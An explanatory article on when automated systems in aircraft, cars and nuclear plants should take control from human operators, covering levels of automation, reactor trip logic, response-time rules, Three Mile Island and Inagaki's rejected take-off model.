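# When machines may take control from their operators in time-critical situations

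## Who holds authority over a machine and how it can change hands

Some machines take control from their operators when the operators do not respond in time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes one such machine, a ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. If its computer predicts that the aircraft will fly into the ground, the system warns the pilot to pull up. A pilot who pulls up hard keeps control. If the pilot does not react, the computer takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre without anyone's consent.

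Reactors, airliners, cars and missile defences have comparable functions, and engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether a machine should have the power to take control from its operator. Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from two engineers, Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba in Japan and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

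### Authority, control and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide what happens and to make the decision take effect. Control is the moment-to-moment work of carrying out that decision, such as moving a rudder or pressing a brake. Responsibility means answering for the outcome. Different parties can hold each of these. An autopilot controls the aircraft in cruising flight, but the pilot keeps authority by being able to switch it off. The pilot also has to answer for an accident.

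A person can also remain responsible without having had a real chance to use their authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame an operator for an accident just because the operator formally held all the authority, if there was almost no time to decide and act. Whether the operator had a real chance depends on the available time and the response time. The available time runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. The response time is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and begin to act, and it varies between people and from one occasion to the next. According to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, an airliner's most urgent terrain warning comes some 20 to 30 seconds before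 the predicted conflict, while a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. Unlike airline pilots, most drivers never train for such moments.

People and computers can share control or trade it. When they share it, both work on the same function at the same time. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's own steering, and a driver with cruise control steers while the computer holds the speed. When they trade control, one performs the whole function and later passes it to the other. Airline pilots trade control on most flights. They usually take off by hand, give the automation the vertical path during the climb and the horizontal path as well during the cruise, then take one or both back for the descent.

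Trading requires more of the machine, which must be able to replace the person completely while it has the function. Either the person or the machine can start the exchange. A pilot starts it by switching on the autopilot. When the computer starts it, based on its own assessment of the situation, the result is a machine-initiated takeover (usually called "machine-initiated trading of authority" in the research literature). Inagaki proposes what he calls situation-adaptive autonomy, in which the person and the machine each hold authority in turn, depending on the situation and the time left.

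### Ten levels of automation

The usual scale for describing how much a computer does on its own has ten steps. It originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and manipulators. The table paraphrases a simplified version of the scale that Sheridan published in 1992.

| Level | What the computer does |
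|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does all the work |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports afterwards only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports afterwards only if its own program calls for a report |
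| 10 | Acts, and takes no account of the person at all |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. A level 5 system acts only if the person approves, a level 6 system acts unless the person objects, and a level 7 system acts regardless and tells the person only afterwards. Someone who is distracted, drowsy or overwhelmed will tend not to respond, so a level 5 system is of little use to them, and levels 6 and 7 have nearly the same effect.

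Inagaki compares how a computer would handle one situation at several levels. A lane-keeping system has been steering a car, and its sensors show that the driver has put hardly any effort into the wheel for a while. The computer is meant to hand back the steering to try to wake the driver up. At level 4 it displays a remark that the driver seems bored, which a drowsy driver may miss. At level 5 it asks whether the driver would like to steer, and must keep steering if the driver doesn't answer. At level 6 it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds unless the driver objects. At level 7 it tells the driver only after handing over, whether or not the driver is ready. At level 8 it hands over without any message, and the driver may watch the car drift towards the edge of the lane while still expecting the system to correct it. The physical handover is the same from level 6 upwards, but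 the driver becomes less aware of who is steering.

Researchers call that last kind of event an automation surprise, meaning that the operator cannot tell what the machine is doing or why. In 1997, Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh added a level 6.5 to make such surprises rarer in emergencies. At this level, the machine acts immediately and announces the action as it begins. When a car is closing fast on the vehicle ahead, a level 4 system alerts the driver to brake, a level 6 system alerts the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond, and a level 6.5 system alerts the driver and brakes at the same time. In a computer simulation that Inagaki reports, crashes were significantly more common at level 4 than at level 6 or 6.5. The simulated driver was modelled to become less vigilant as the automation kept working well, so the result shows the consequences of inattention but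 not how common it is on real roads.

The best level also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes another simulation, which compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

Inagaki draws the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6, although a level 6 system still leaves the person a veto. The veto is useful only if the person can respond before it runs out, and the ground avoidance system in the opening example, which he places at level 6, takes over because the pilot has not responded.

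### Emergency logic and executive logic

A machine that can take over needs a rule for when to do it. The simplest rule is to change the division of work whenever a specified critical event occurs. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes two ways of responding to such an event, drawing on a 1985 report by Barnes and Grossman. Under emergency logic, the machine carries out the whole process with no human involvement, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical range. Under executive logic, it completes all the preparatory steps by itself but needs the pilot's input for the final decision. On the scale, executive logic is at level 5 and emergency logic is at level 7 or above.

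The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system had one mode that required an operator to fire and another that did not. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepared a missile for launch when a critical event occurred, such as an enemy aircraft reaching a specified range, but an operator still had to press the fire button. The fully automated mode omitted this step because there was too little time for an operator to react. Even in that mode, the ship's commander exercised some authority by setting the rules for the current environment before any fighting began.

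Rules of this kind appeal largely because they are easy to build, but they trigger the same response to an event whether the operator is struggling or coping well. Parasuraman and colleagues add that even a small set of rules may interact in unforeseen ways in complicated surroundings. A system could instead monitor the operator's workload, heart rate or steering effort, and step in only when the operator falls behind. It would then depend on measuring the operator's state accurately from one second to the next, which is hard to do.

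### Late action, wrong action and what a machine can do about them

An operator can fail in two ways that matter for takeover. In late action, the operator has not done what the situation requires, as when a distracted driver fails to brake after the car ahead brakes hard. In wrong action, the operator is doing something the situation forbids, such as starting to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind in the next lane. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that wrong action is harder for a computer to detect. Sensors can easily register whether a driver is braking, but to stop a lane change early, the computer has to infer what the driver intends, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror.

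In either case the machine can support the person by warning, such as sounding a tone that urges the driver to brake, or by acting, such as braking for the driver. A warning helps only if the person heeds it in time, so acting would always work at least as well if the computer were never mistaken. But computers do make mistakes, and while a mistaken warning is annoying, mistaken emergency braking may get the car hit from behind.

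Automatic interventions can go wrong in three ways. A false activation is an intervention when there is no danger. In a nuisance activation, the hazard may be real, but the operator judges the intervention unneeded or too early. A missed activation is a failure to intervene when there is danger. Reducing one type of mistake tends to increase another. For instance, a computer that waits for more evidence before warning a driver will raise fewer false alarms but leave the driver less time to react.

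Support by action can be hard or soft. Under hard protection, the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by applying more force. Hard protection prevents the most accidents when the computer is right, but the driver cannot override the computer when it is wrong.

In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan summarise, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did and the simulated computer never misread the traffic. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. The conjecture is sensible, though it rests on a small body of work, and it suggests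 that a driver's late actions and wrong actions may call for different designs.

### The case for human final authority, and Rouse's objection

The opposing principle is that the human operator must remain the final authority over the automation. Its best-known statements come from David Woods in 1989 and from NASA researcher Charles Billings in his 1997 book *Aviation Automation*, which grew out of his earlier technical papers.

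In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) starts from the pilot in command's responsibility for the safety of the flight. US aviation rules give that pilot nearly unlimited authority to meet this obligation. Billings argues from this that a pilot must be involved in the operation to command it, which requires knowing what is going on. The pilot must also be able to monitor automated systems, because they fail, and digital ones are apt to fail unpredictably. The systems must therefore behave predictably in normal operation, so that the pilot can recognise a departure from it. Billings also wants automation to monitor the crew, and each side to know what the other intends.

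Billings also has a practical reason for keeping people in charge. Weather changes, and aircraft sometimes break in ways no designer planned for, as when a DC-10's engine failed catastrophically and the aircraft came down at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out a faint signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and improvise from earlier experience. Billings thought that computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains and might never match human flexibility. He was judging the computers of 1991, and technical progress could weaken this argument more than the rest of his case, including his argument from responsibility.

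Inagaki rejects the principle as a universal rule but offers another argument for it. If an unreliable computer may take over at any moment, the operator has to watch it constantly while also doing the job the computer was supposed to make easier.

In 1988 William Rouse, an engineer who had worked on adaptive aids for pilots since the 1970s, identified a gap in this principle. People most need help when they are overloaded, which is also when they are least able to ask for it. Anyone with enough attention to spare to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that the aid would sometimes have to start the exchange.

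Experiments partly support Rouse. Among the laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews, one from 1993 found that tired participants handling several tasks became less likely to switch on automation meant to relieve them, and another from 1994 found that leaving the switch to people might work less well when the workload could jump suddenly. Two others favored letting people choose. In a 1991 study, participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they controlled the timing of automation, and a 1993 comparison of executive and emergency logic found a slight disadvantage when the computer chose. None of these studies tested people in a last-second emergency, where Rouse's point should be strongest.

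Supporters of human authority have mostly answered the objection by allowing exceptions. Billings accepted that automation must handle tasks too time-critical for people to perform effectively. Parasuraman and colleagues report a similar rule in the Pilot's Associate, a US military programme to build a computer assistant for fighter pilots. The system was to act without consent only where inaction would have immediate and dire consequences. Woods has since acknowledged a different weakness. In remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, he said that a model of safety that depends on pilots' skills is brittle, because those skills erode when the automation works well. He proposed more practice in non-routine situations, which would not change who holds authority.

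Inagaki discusses one accident that automatic intervention might have prevented and another in which the automation worked against the pilot. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a ground warning and applied full thrust, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have saved it. The pilots would probably not have objected, since this would have served what they were trying to do. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot countered the pilot's downward push with a stronger command to climb, the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

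Inagaki argues that authority should depend on the situation. In his analysis of rejected take-offs, neither the pilot nor the computer should hold it at every speed. Whether this approach is right for a given machine depends on whether the available time is shorter than a person needs and how often the computer misreads the situation. It also depends on whether the computer's mistakes, including those nobody can override, do less harm than the human delays or errors it is meant to correct.

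## Nuclear reactor shutdown and the time operators need

In a nuclear power plant, whether a machine or a person responds to a fault depends largely on the time available. The protection system automatically handles faults that need a response within seconds or minutes, and designers may leave slower ones to the control-room crew.

The best-known protective action is to shut the reactor down, which engineers call a trip or a scram. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system opens either of two circuit breakers, the magnets lose their current and the rods drop into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Nobody has to approve the trip, so it is at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. After a trip, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat,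 so the protection system can also start pumps that inject cooling water.

### Voting and completion

Several separate sets of sensors and circuits, called channels, measure each important quantity, such as coolant pressure. Each channel sends a trip signal if its reading passes a set limit. A common arrangement has four channels, and trip signals from any two of them shut down the reactor.

Requiring two of four channels to agree before the reactor trips keeps both missed and false trips rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel misses a real danger once in 100 times, reports a false one once in 100 times, and fails independently of the others. The system misses a danger only if at least three channels miss it, about 4 times in a million. It trips falsely only if at least two channels report a false danger at once, about 6 times in 10,000. If one vote were enough, the system would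 almost never miss a danger, but it would trip falsely about 4 times in 100.

These figures depend on the channels failing independently. If a shared fault disabled all four once in every 1,000 demands, the system would miss dangers about 250 times as often as calculated. Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey had a shared fault in its breakers, downstream of the channels. According to *Issue 75*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor failed to trip automatically on 22 February 1983 and again three days later. Both breakers received the signal but stayed closed because poor maintenance had let the same part wear out in each. Operators tripped the reactor by hand both times.

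The main standard for these systems is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition to the commission's rules, which still relied on the 1991 edition. The 2018 edition has a clause on common-cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks. The clause would require designers to address any such failure that could defeat a safety function.

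A protective action must also run to completion once it begins. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applied this requirement to actions that operators start by hand, citing IEEE 279, the forerunner of IEEE 603. IEEE 603 applies it to automatic actions too, and a person must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal.

One reason for the requirement is that a successful action often removes the signal that triggered it. If the injection pumps stopped as soon as the pressure recovered, the pressure might fall again and the plant could swing back and forth. Interrupting a sequence might also leave a pump running against a closed valve. The requirement doesn't specify how soon after completion an operator may intervene, so regulators have needed separate rules for that.

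### The 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for ONR inspectors, adds that these systems should be able to work unaided for that long, for example by having enough cooling water. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets the same 30 minutes for existing reactors and wants any exception justified. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions in the plant.

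ONR measures the time from when the operator receives the alarm, while the European association measures it from the event that caused the fault. In an invented example, a cooling system must start within 50 minutes of the alarm. The crew needs 12 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, then 8 minutes to act. Under ONR's method, the designer may not assume that the crew begins to act before minute 30, so the crew finishes at minute 38, with 12 minutes to spare. If the limit were 35 minutes, the design would fail, even though this crew would actually finish by minute 20. If a crew needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, the designer could not assume any action before minute 40.

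The 30 minutes is a design principle and, as ONR acknowledges, doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators take. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who is already at the controls, gets a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane may not need half an hour. The principle covers only the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. For probabilistic risk estimates, analysts instead use their best estimate of how long the crew will take.

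Under the same guide, operators should be able to start a safety system before the automation does, and to step in if it fails to work properly. During the first 30 minutes, however, they should not be able to disable or weaken a system that is working correctly while the protection signal still requires it. In the previous section's terms, this is hard protection against one kind of wrong action, but operators can still correct the automation's omissions.

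American practice puts more weight on calculated times. A draft standard from around 1980, ANSI N660, started with the time between the event and the plant exceeding a design limit. The designer subtracted the time before the first alarm and the time the equipment would need to take effect. The operator had the remaining time to act, and if it was too short under two time tests, the designer had to automate the action. The draft allowed more time for rare and severe accidents, because operators would be under more stress and less familiar with the procedures.

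The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the corresponding standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and document the time requirements for manual actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024. The intervals in the 1994 edition were minimum times that a design had to provide before it could rely on an operator. ANS did not intend them as estimates of how fast operators act.

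### Comparing the available time with the response time

Time rules like these stand in for a comparison between A, the time available after subtracting alarm and equipment delays, and R, the operator's response time. The operator is too late whenever R is greater than A. Since R varies between people and occasions, the useful number is the probability that R exceeds A. This probability is 1 − F(A), where F(A) is the share of responses that take no longer than A.

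Comparing A with the average response time can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time has a bell curve, so most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. If the median is 1.0 second and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, the average response takes about 1.08 seconds, well inside a limit of 1.5 seconds. But on the logarithmic scale, the limit is only ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.01, standard deviations above the median, so about 16% of responses would come too late.

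More responses miss the limit when response times vary more, even if the median stays the same. With a standard deviation of 0.8, about 31% would be late. Variation in the available time can also make more responses late. If the original operator had 1 second in half of all emergencies and 2 seconds in the other half, the average would still be 1.5 seconds, but about 27% of responses would be late.

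A designer can also start from a tolerable failure rate and calculate how much time to provide. In the original example, the limit would have to be about 2.5 seconds for 1% of responses to be late, and about 4.4 seconds, more than four times the median, for one in 10,000 to be late. A control-room crew with a median of 5 minutes and the same relative spread would need about 22 minutes to achieve the one-in-10,000 rate. Real response times may not follow this curve, and the slowest responses, which matter most here, are the hardest to measure. The same reasoning applies to drivers' braking times and to the few seconds that Boeing assumed a 737 MAX pilot would need.

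The designer should therefore consider automating the action when the probability of a late operator response is higher than the plant can tolerate, even if the average operator would respond in time.

Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984) took a similar approach for the NRC in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*. They combined simulator experiments, records of real events and analyses of operators' tasks into a computer model that predicted a distribution of completion times. Its predictions for a stuck relief valve broadly agreed with records of real events, though the researchers wanted more extensive tests. They also criticised the N660 draft for treating reliability as depending only on time. They argued that too little time may guarantee failure, but that operators with enough time can still fail, since a person can respond promptly and do the wrong thing.

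Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, shows what can go wrong when a plant owner relies on a single time. After a leak, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and the crew must switch them to recirculated water before the tank runs low. The switch involved more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner introduced a new procedure based on an assumed time of 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak.

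According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), inspectors found too little evidence that crews could act in time in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the timed trials left out the extra steps it would require. The owner's analysis also ignored plausible mistakes by the crew. In effect, the owner had timed the easier cases and left out the slowest responses.

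### The machine's own errors

The response-time criterion leaves out the machine's own errors. If the operator would be late 16% of the time, that is a reason to automate only if the machine fails less often and its false activations do no more harm than the late responses would.

In 1982 the NRC made a rough comparison of automatic safety controls and trained operators while considering whether to automate more of the operators' emergency work. The NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that the controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, the controls are 100 times as reliable as the operators at first and ten times as reliable later. The figures were not measured, and they covered only failures to act correctly on demand. The NRC acknowledged that a more detailed analysis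 might change its comparison of benefits and costs by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

False activations matter less in a reactor's trip system than in most machines that take control. An unnecessary trip interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the equipment, but it usually leaves the reactor safer than before. A designer can therefore accept a fair number of false trips to avoid one missed trip. An aircraft has no equivalent to a trip because it cannot stop in mid-air. The advantage is smaller for a reactor's emergency cooling, where needless injection can overfill the cooling circuit and force water out through its relief valves.

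### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The protection system shut down the reactor within about eight seconds. A relief valve that had opened to limit the pressure then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, the protection system detected the low pressure and started the high-pressure injection pumps. Within another three minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and reduced the flow from the other.

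The operators were following their training, which had taught them not to let the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling circuit, fill up with water. The circuit was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere pushed up the level in the pressuriser, so the operators concluded that the circuit held too much. No instrument showed directly how much water covered the core. A light on the control panel made the relief valve appear closed, but it showed only the command sent to the valve. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the core was severely damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

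The accident is strong evidence for protecting a correct automatic action from operators. The injection pumps would very probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running. Under ONR's current principle, a plant's design should prevent operators from doing what they did, since the pressure was still low enough to require injection.

But the accident does not show that the automation could have managed alone. It could not recognise or isolate the stuck valve, and a person eventually did so. The plant's instruments had also misled the operators. A design that kept the pumps running but left those instruments unchanged would have prevented this mistake, but it would not have helped the crew understand the next one.

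The response-time criterion alone would not have been enough to identify the problem, because the operators responded within minutes but took the wrong action. The 30-minute rule is more relevant to the accident because it is meant to give people time to understand what is happening before they have to act.

Many of the changes that followed were meant to help operators understand a fault. Inagaki mentions the lesson that it may sometimes be better to suppress some alarms. The industry also adopted symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to conditions such as low pressure even when they do not yet know the cause. Kozinsky and colleagues expected these procedures to replace much of the diagnosis with rules, which should make the response faster and more reliable. The NRC closed its question about automating operator actions in 2000 without adding requirements, citing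 these procedures, better training, plant-specific simulators and completed risk examinations at every operating plant.

### Operators and automation in simulated emergencies

Accidents rarely show what would have happened if authority had been divided differently, so researchers use simulated plants. In *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks*, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had participants control a simulated continuous process in which faults occurred. The researchers varied how reliably the automation diagnosed the faults, how the faults developed, and whether participants managed them manually or with adaptive automation. They measured how closely participants controlled the process, whether participants avoided accidents and needless shutdowns, and how much they trusted the automation and themselves.

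Participants had difficulty controlling the process only while they were also managing a fault, which supports Rouse's point that people have least attention to spare when they most need help. The automation's reliability strongly affected their trust in it but not their confidence in themselves. The researchers concluded that the automation must have final authority when time is critical. But participants also prevented some unnecessary shutdowns by catching the automation's false activations, which is a reason to keep a person involved when there is time to check the diagnosis.

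In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), Itoh, Inagaki and Moray regarded such an arrangement as necessary for safety but did not think it was obvious that people would accept it.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) studied the rupture of a steam generator tube. In this accident, radioactive water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into the separate circuit that makes steam for the turbine. The emergency procedure has seven steps, each made up of several smaller tasks. Shutting off the flow in one pipe, for example, involves sending a command to a valve, moving the valve and checking its position. The researchers built a network of these tasks and assigned each to the operator or the automation. They then ran many randomised simulations at levels 5, 6 and 7, with different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were.

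Inagaki reports that level 6 was the fastest. It was probably faster than level 5 because the automation did not have to wait for permission. It may have been faster than level 7, the least taxing of the three, because the operator could step in when the automation failed. Both the operator and the plant were simulated, so the ranking depends on the reliabilities that the researchers assumed.

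## Rejected take-offs and the mathematical case for shifting authority

A pilot whose engine fails during the take-off run has one or two seconds to choose between stopping and flying, and the right choice depends on the aircraft's speed at that moment. By contrast, a nuclear plant's designers can often give its operators half an hour to understand a fault. Inagaki (1998), in *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す*, an article on the aims of human-centred automation, lists the take-off decision as one of the three most urgent in aviation, along with escaping a sudden shift of wind at low altitude and responding to a ground-proximity warning.

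In a detailed mathematical paper from 2000, Inagaki also claims to prove that designers should neither fully automate the take-off decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

### V1 and the time it leaves

In a rejected take-off, the crew abandons the take-off while the aircraft is still on the runway. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, the rule is that the pilot stops. If it fails at V1 or above, the pilot continues the take-off, climbs away without the failed engine and then makes an emergency landing.

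V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can reject the take-off and still stop on the remaining runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue the take-off with a failed engine and climb to 35 feet by the end of the runway. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and the conditions that affect lift.

To reject a take-off, the pilot must have started to stop by V1, the take-off decision speed, not just decided to. Before pulling back the throttles, the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened and judge whether it warrants stopping.

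Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. If an alert sounds at 137 knots, a pilot who needs 1.5 seconds to react will begin to stop at 143 knots, which is too late. A computer that needs half a second will begin at 139 knots, just in time. At these speeds the aircraft covers about 72 metres of runway every second.

Inagaki reports, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000 and that about one rejected take-off in 1,000 ends in an overrun, or roughly one overrun for every 3 million take-offs. Inagaki adds that the crew had rejected the take-off above V1 in 58% of the overruns, and that continuing the take-off or using the correct stopping technique could have prevented 80% of the accidents.

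A Korean study of how quickly airline pilots switch from taking off to stopping reports similar evidence. In *항공기비행규정 (AFM) 과 현장조종사의 이륙단념 전환시간 비교에 관한 연구*, Noh counts 94 rejected take-off accidents from 1959 to 2000, all of them overruns, and cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the main cause was beginning the stop after passing the decision speed.

These figures are good evidence that pilots sometimes stop when they should continue. But they leave out the high-speed stops that ended safely and the crashes that followed a decision to continue, so they cannot show that a computer would have chosen better overall.

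### Situation-adaptive autonomy as a theory

Under Inagaki's theory of situation-adaptive autonomy, the level of automation should change with the situation and, if safety requires it, may rise to level 6 or higher, where the computer can act without anyone's approval. Allowing those levels contradicts the principle that a human must always have final authority, which in effect limits automation to level 5.

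Inagaki's 1998 article presents the dispute as a choice between two designs. Design A carries out commands and may suggest actions, but never acts without permission. Design B can also act by itself when certain conditions hold. Design A makes it easier for operators to know what the machine is doing, while design B can make up for their errors. Inagaki points out that a rule allowing only design A limits how good the best available system can be.

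A designer who may choose either design can still choose design A, so the best system under the wider choice is at least as safe as the best one under the narrower choice, although the designer may still choose badly. Restricting the designer to design A does harm only if design B is strictly better in some situation, so Inagaki needed an example of such a situation.

The take-off decision is a suitable example because time matters as much as accuracy. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) contrast Inagaki's model with Sheridan and Parasuraman's 2000 analysis. Both compare the expected value of human and machine decisions, but the 2000 analysis accounts only for whether the decisions are correct. Inagaki's model also accounts for whether the action comes soon enough, as in the comparison of available time and response time for reactor operators.

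### How the model works

The model starts when an engine failure alert sounds, and it allows for the alert to be false. The share of alerts that are real depends on how often engines fail as well as on how good the sensor is. If the sensor never misses a failure, this share, p, is roughly

p = q / (q + f)

where q is the chance of an engine failure during a take-off and f is the chance of a false alert. With invented figures of one failure in 100,000 take-offs and one false alert in 400,000, 80% of alerts are real. If false alerts were as common as failures, only half would be real, even though the sensor would still give a false alert in just one take-off in 100,000.

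The pilot then judges whether the alert is real or false, and may be right, wrong, or unable to decide. Inagaki considers two policies for an undecided pilot. A trustful pilot assumes the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes it is working. Whatever the decision, some time passes before the pilot acts.

Finally, the model assigns a loss to each wrong or late decision, which varies with the situation. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the conditional expected loss, meaning the average loss when an alert sounds. Inagaki calculates it for a computer, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot. C, T and D below stand for these three losses, and the best choice is the one with the lowest value.

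Inagaki divides the take-off run into phases according to when the alert sounds:

| When the alert sounds | Order of expected losses | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | D < T ≤ C | The pilot |
| Nearer V1 | D < T, with no fixed place for C | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can begin to stop in time | D < T, with no fixed place for C | Depends on the situation |
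| Almost at V1, when neither can begin to stop in time | C < D < T | The computer |

In the last phase, the computer always continues the take-off, which is the right decision because nobody can begin to stop by V1. Pilots do worse because they may not realise that it is too late to stop, especially as the engine failed before V1, when the rule is to stop. In the terms used earlier, the computer is protecting the aircraft against a wrong action rather than a late one.

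In a later summary of the proof, Inagaki adds a condition to the last result: the computer must have authority almost at V1 if the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.

The distrustful policy resembles what pilots call being "go-minded", or inclined to continue when in doubt. According to Inagaki's chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua, this policy remains effective as the aircraft nears V1, even when the pilot is very uncertain about the situation.

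### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows where these orderings come from. The formulas and numbers that follow are illustrations, not Inagaki's own. Suppose that the pilot judges an alert correctly with probability r, judges it wrongly with probability e, and hesitates with probability h. The computer always believes the alert, and it stops the aircraft immediately if there is still time. There are three possible losses:

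- N is the loss from stopping for a false alert.
- G is the loss from continuing with a failed engine.
- S is the extra loss when a pilot stops, because the pilot starts later than the computer would.

The computer's only mistake is to stop for a false alert, so

C = (1 − p)N

A trustful pilot stops when undecided, which gives

T = p[eG + (r + h)S] + (1 − p)(e + h)(N + S)

A distrustful pilot continues when undecided, which gives

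D = p[(e + h)G + rS] + (1 − p)e(N + S)

Suppose 80% of alerts are real, and the pilot is right 80% of the time, wrong 10% and undecided 10%. Far below V1, a needless stop causes a loss of 10 units through delay and inconvenience. Continuing with a failed engine causes a loss of only 2, because the pilot will soon notice the problem and still have plenty of runway. Stopping slightly late adds no loss. The computer's expected loss is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.56 for the trustful pilot and 0.52 for the distrustful pilot. Pilots do better here because they recognise most false alerts and lose nothing by taking a moment to think.

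Nearer V1, suppose a needless stop carries a loss of 20, since hard braking from high speed is risky, and continuing with a failed engine carries a loss of 10. The pilot's delay now adds a loss of 5, which could represent a 1-in-200 chance of an overrun with a loss of 1,000. The computer's expected loss is 4, compared with 5.4 for the trustful pilot and 5.3 for the distrustful one. The computer is now the best choice because the loss from delay is larger.

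The formulas change once it is too late for anyone to stop safely. The computer continues the take-off, which is correct, so its loss is zero. Suppose that one in ten pilots who believe the engine has failed do not realise it is too late and stop anyway, with a loss 50 greater than if they had continued. The expected loss is then 3.8 for the trustful pilot and 3.3 for the distrustful one.

With the same illustrative reaction times and V1 still at 140 knots, only the computer can begin to stop the aircraft in time if the alert comes between 134 and 138 knots, a phase that lasts about one second. If the alert comes between 138 and 140 knots, a phase of about half a second, neither the pilot nor the computer can. Under the model, the computer should therefore have authority for a very short part of the run, though a mistake then can have severe consequences.

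### "Engine failure", "Go" and "Abort"

A designer who wants the pilot to keep authority could instead improve the alert. The usual "Engine failure" message identifies the fault but not what to do about it. Because the right response is to stop below V1 and continue above it, the pilot has to apply that rule to the current speed within a second or two. Inagaki attributes some of the pilots' errors to this step. If the message were "Go" or "Abort", the computer would do this step for the pilot.

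In the model, this change removes the computer's advantage once it is too late to stop. A pilot who sees "Go" and obeys it does exactly what the computer would have done, so all three expected losses are equal. Even in this phase, where the case for computer authority seemed clearest, the proof therefore requires either that authority or a better message that the pilot follows.

The new message does not settle the phase just before, when the computer can still begin to stop in time but the pilot cannot, because a pilot needs time to react to an "Abort" message. Whether the computer should act by itself in this phase still depends on the situation.

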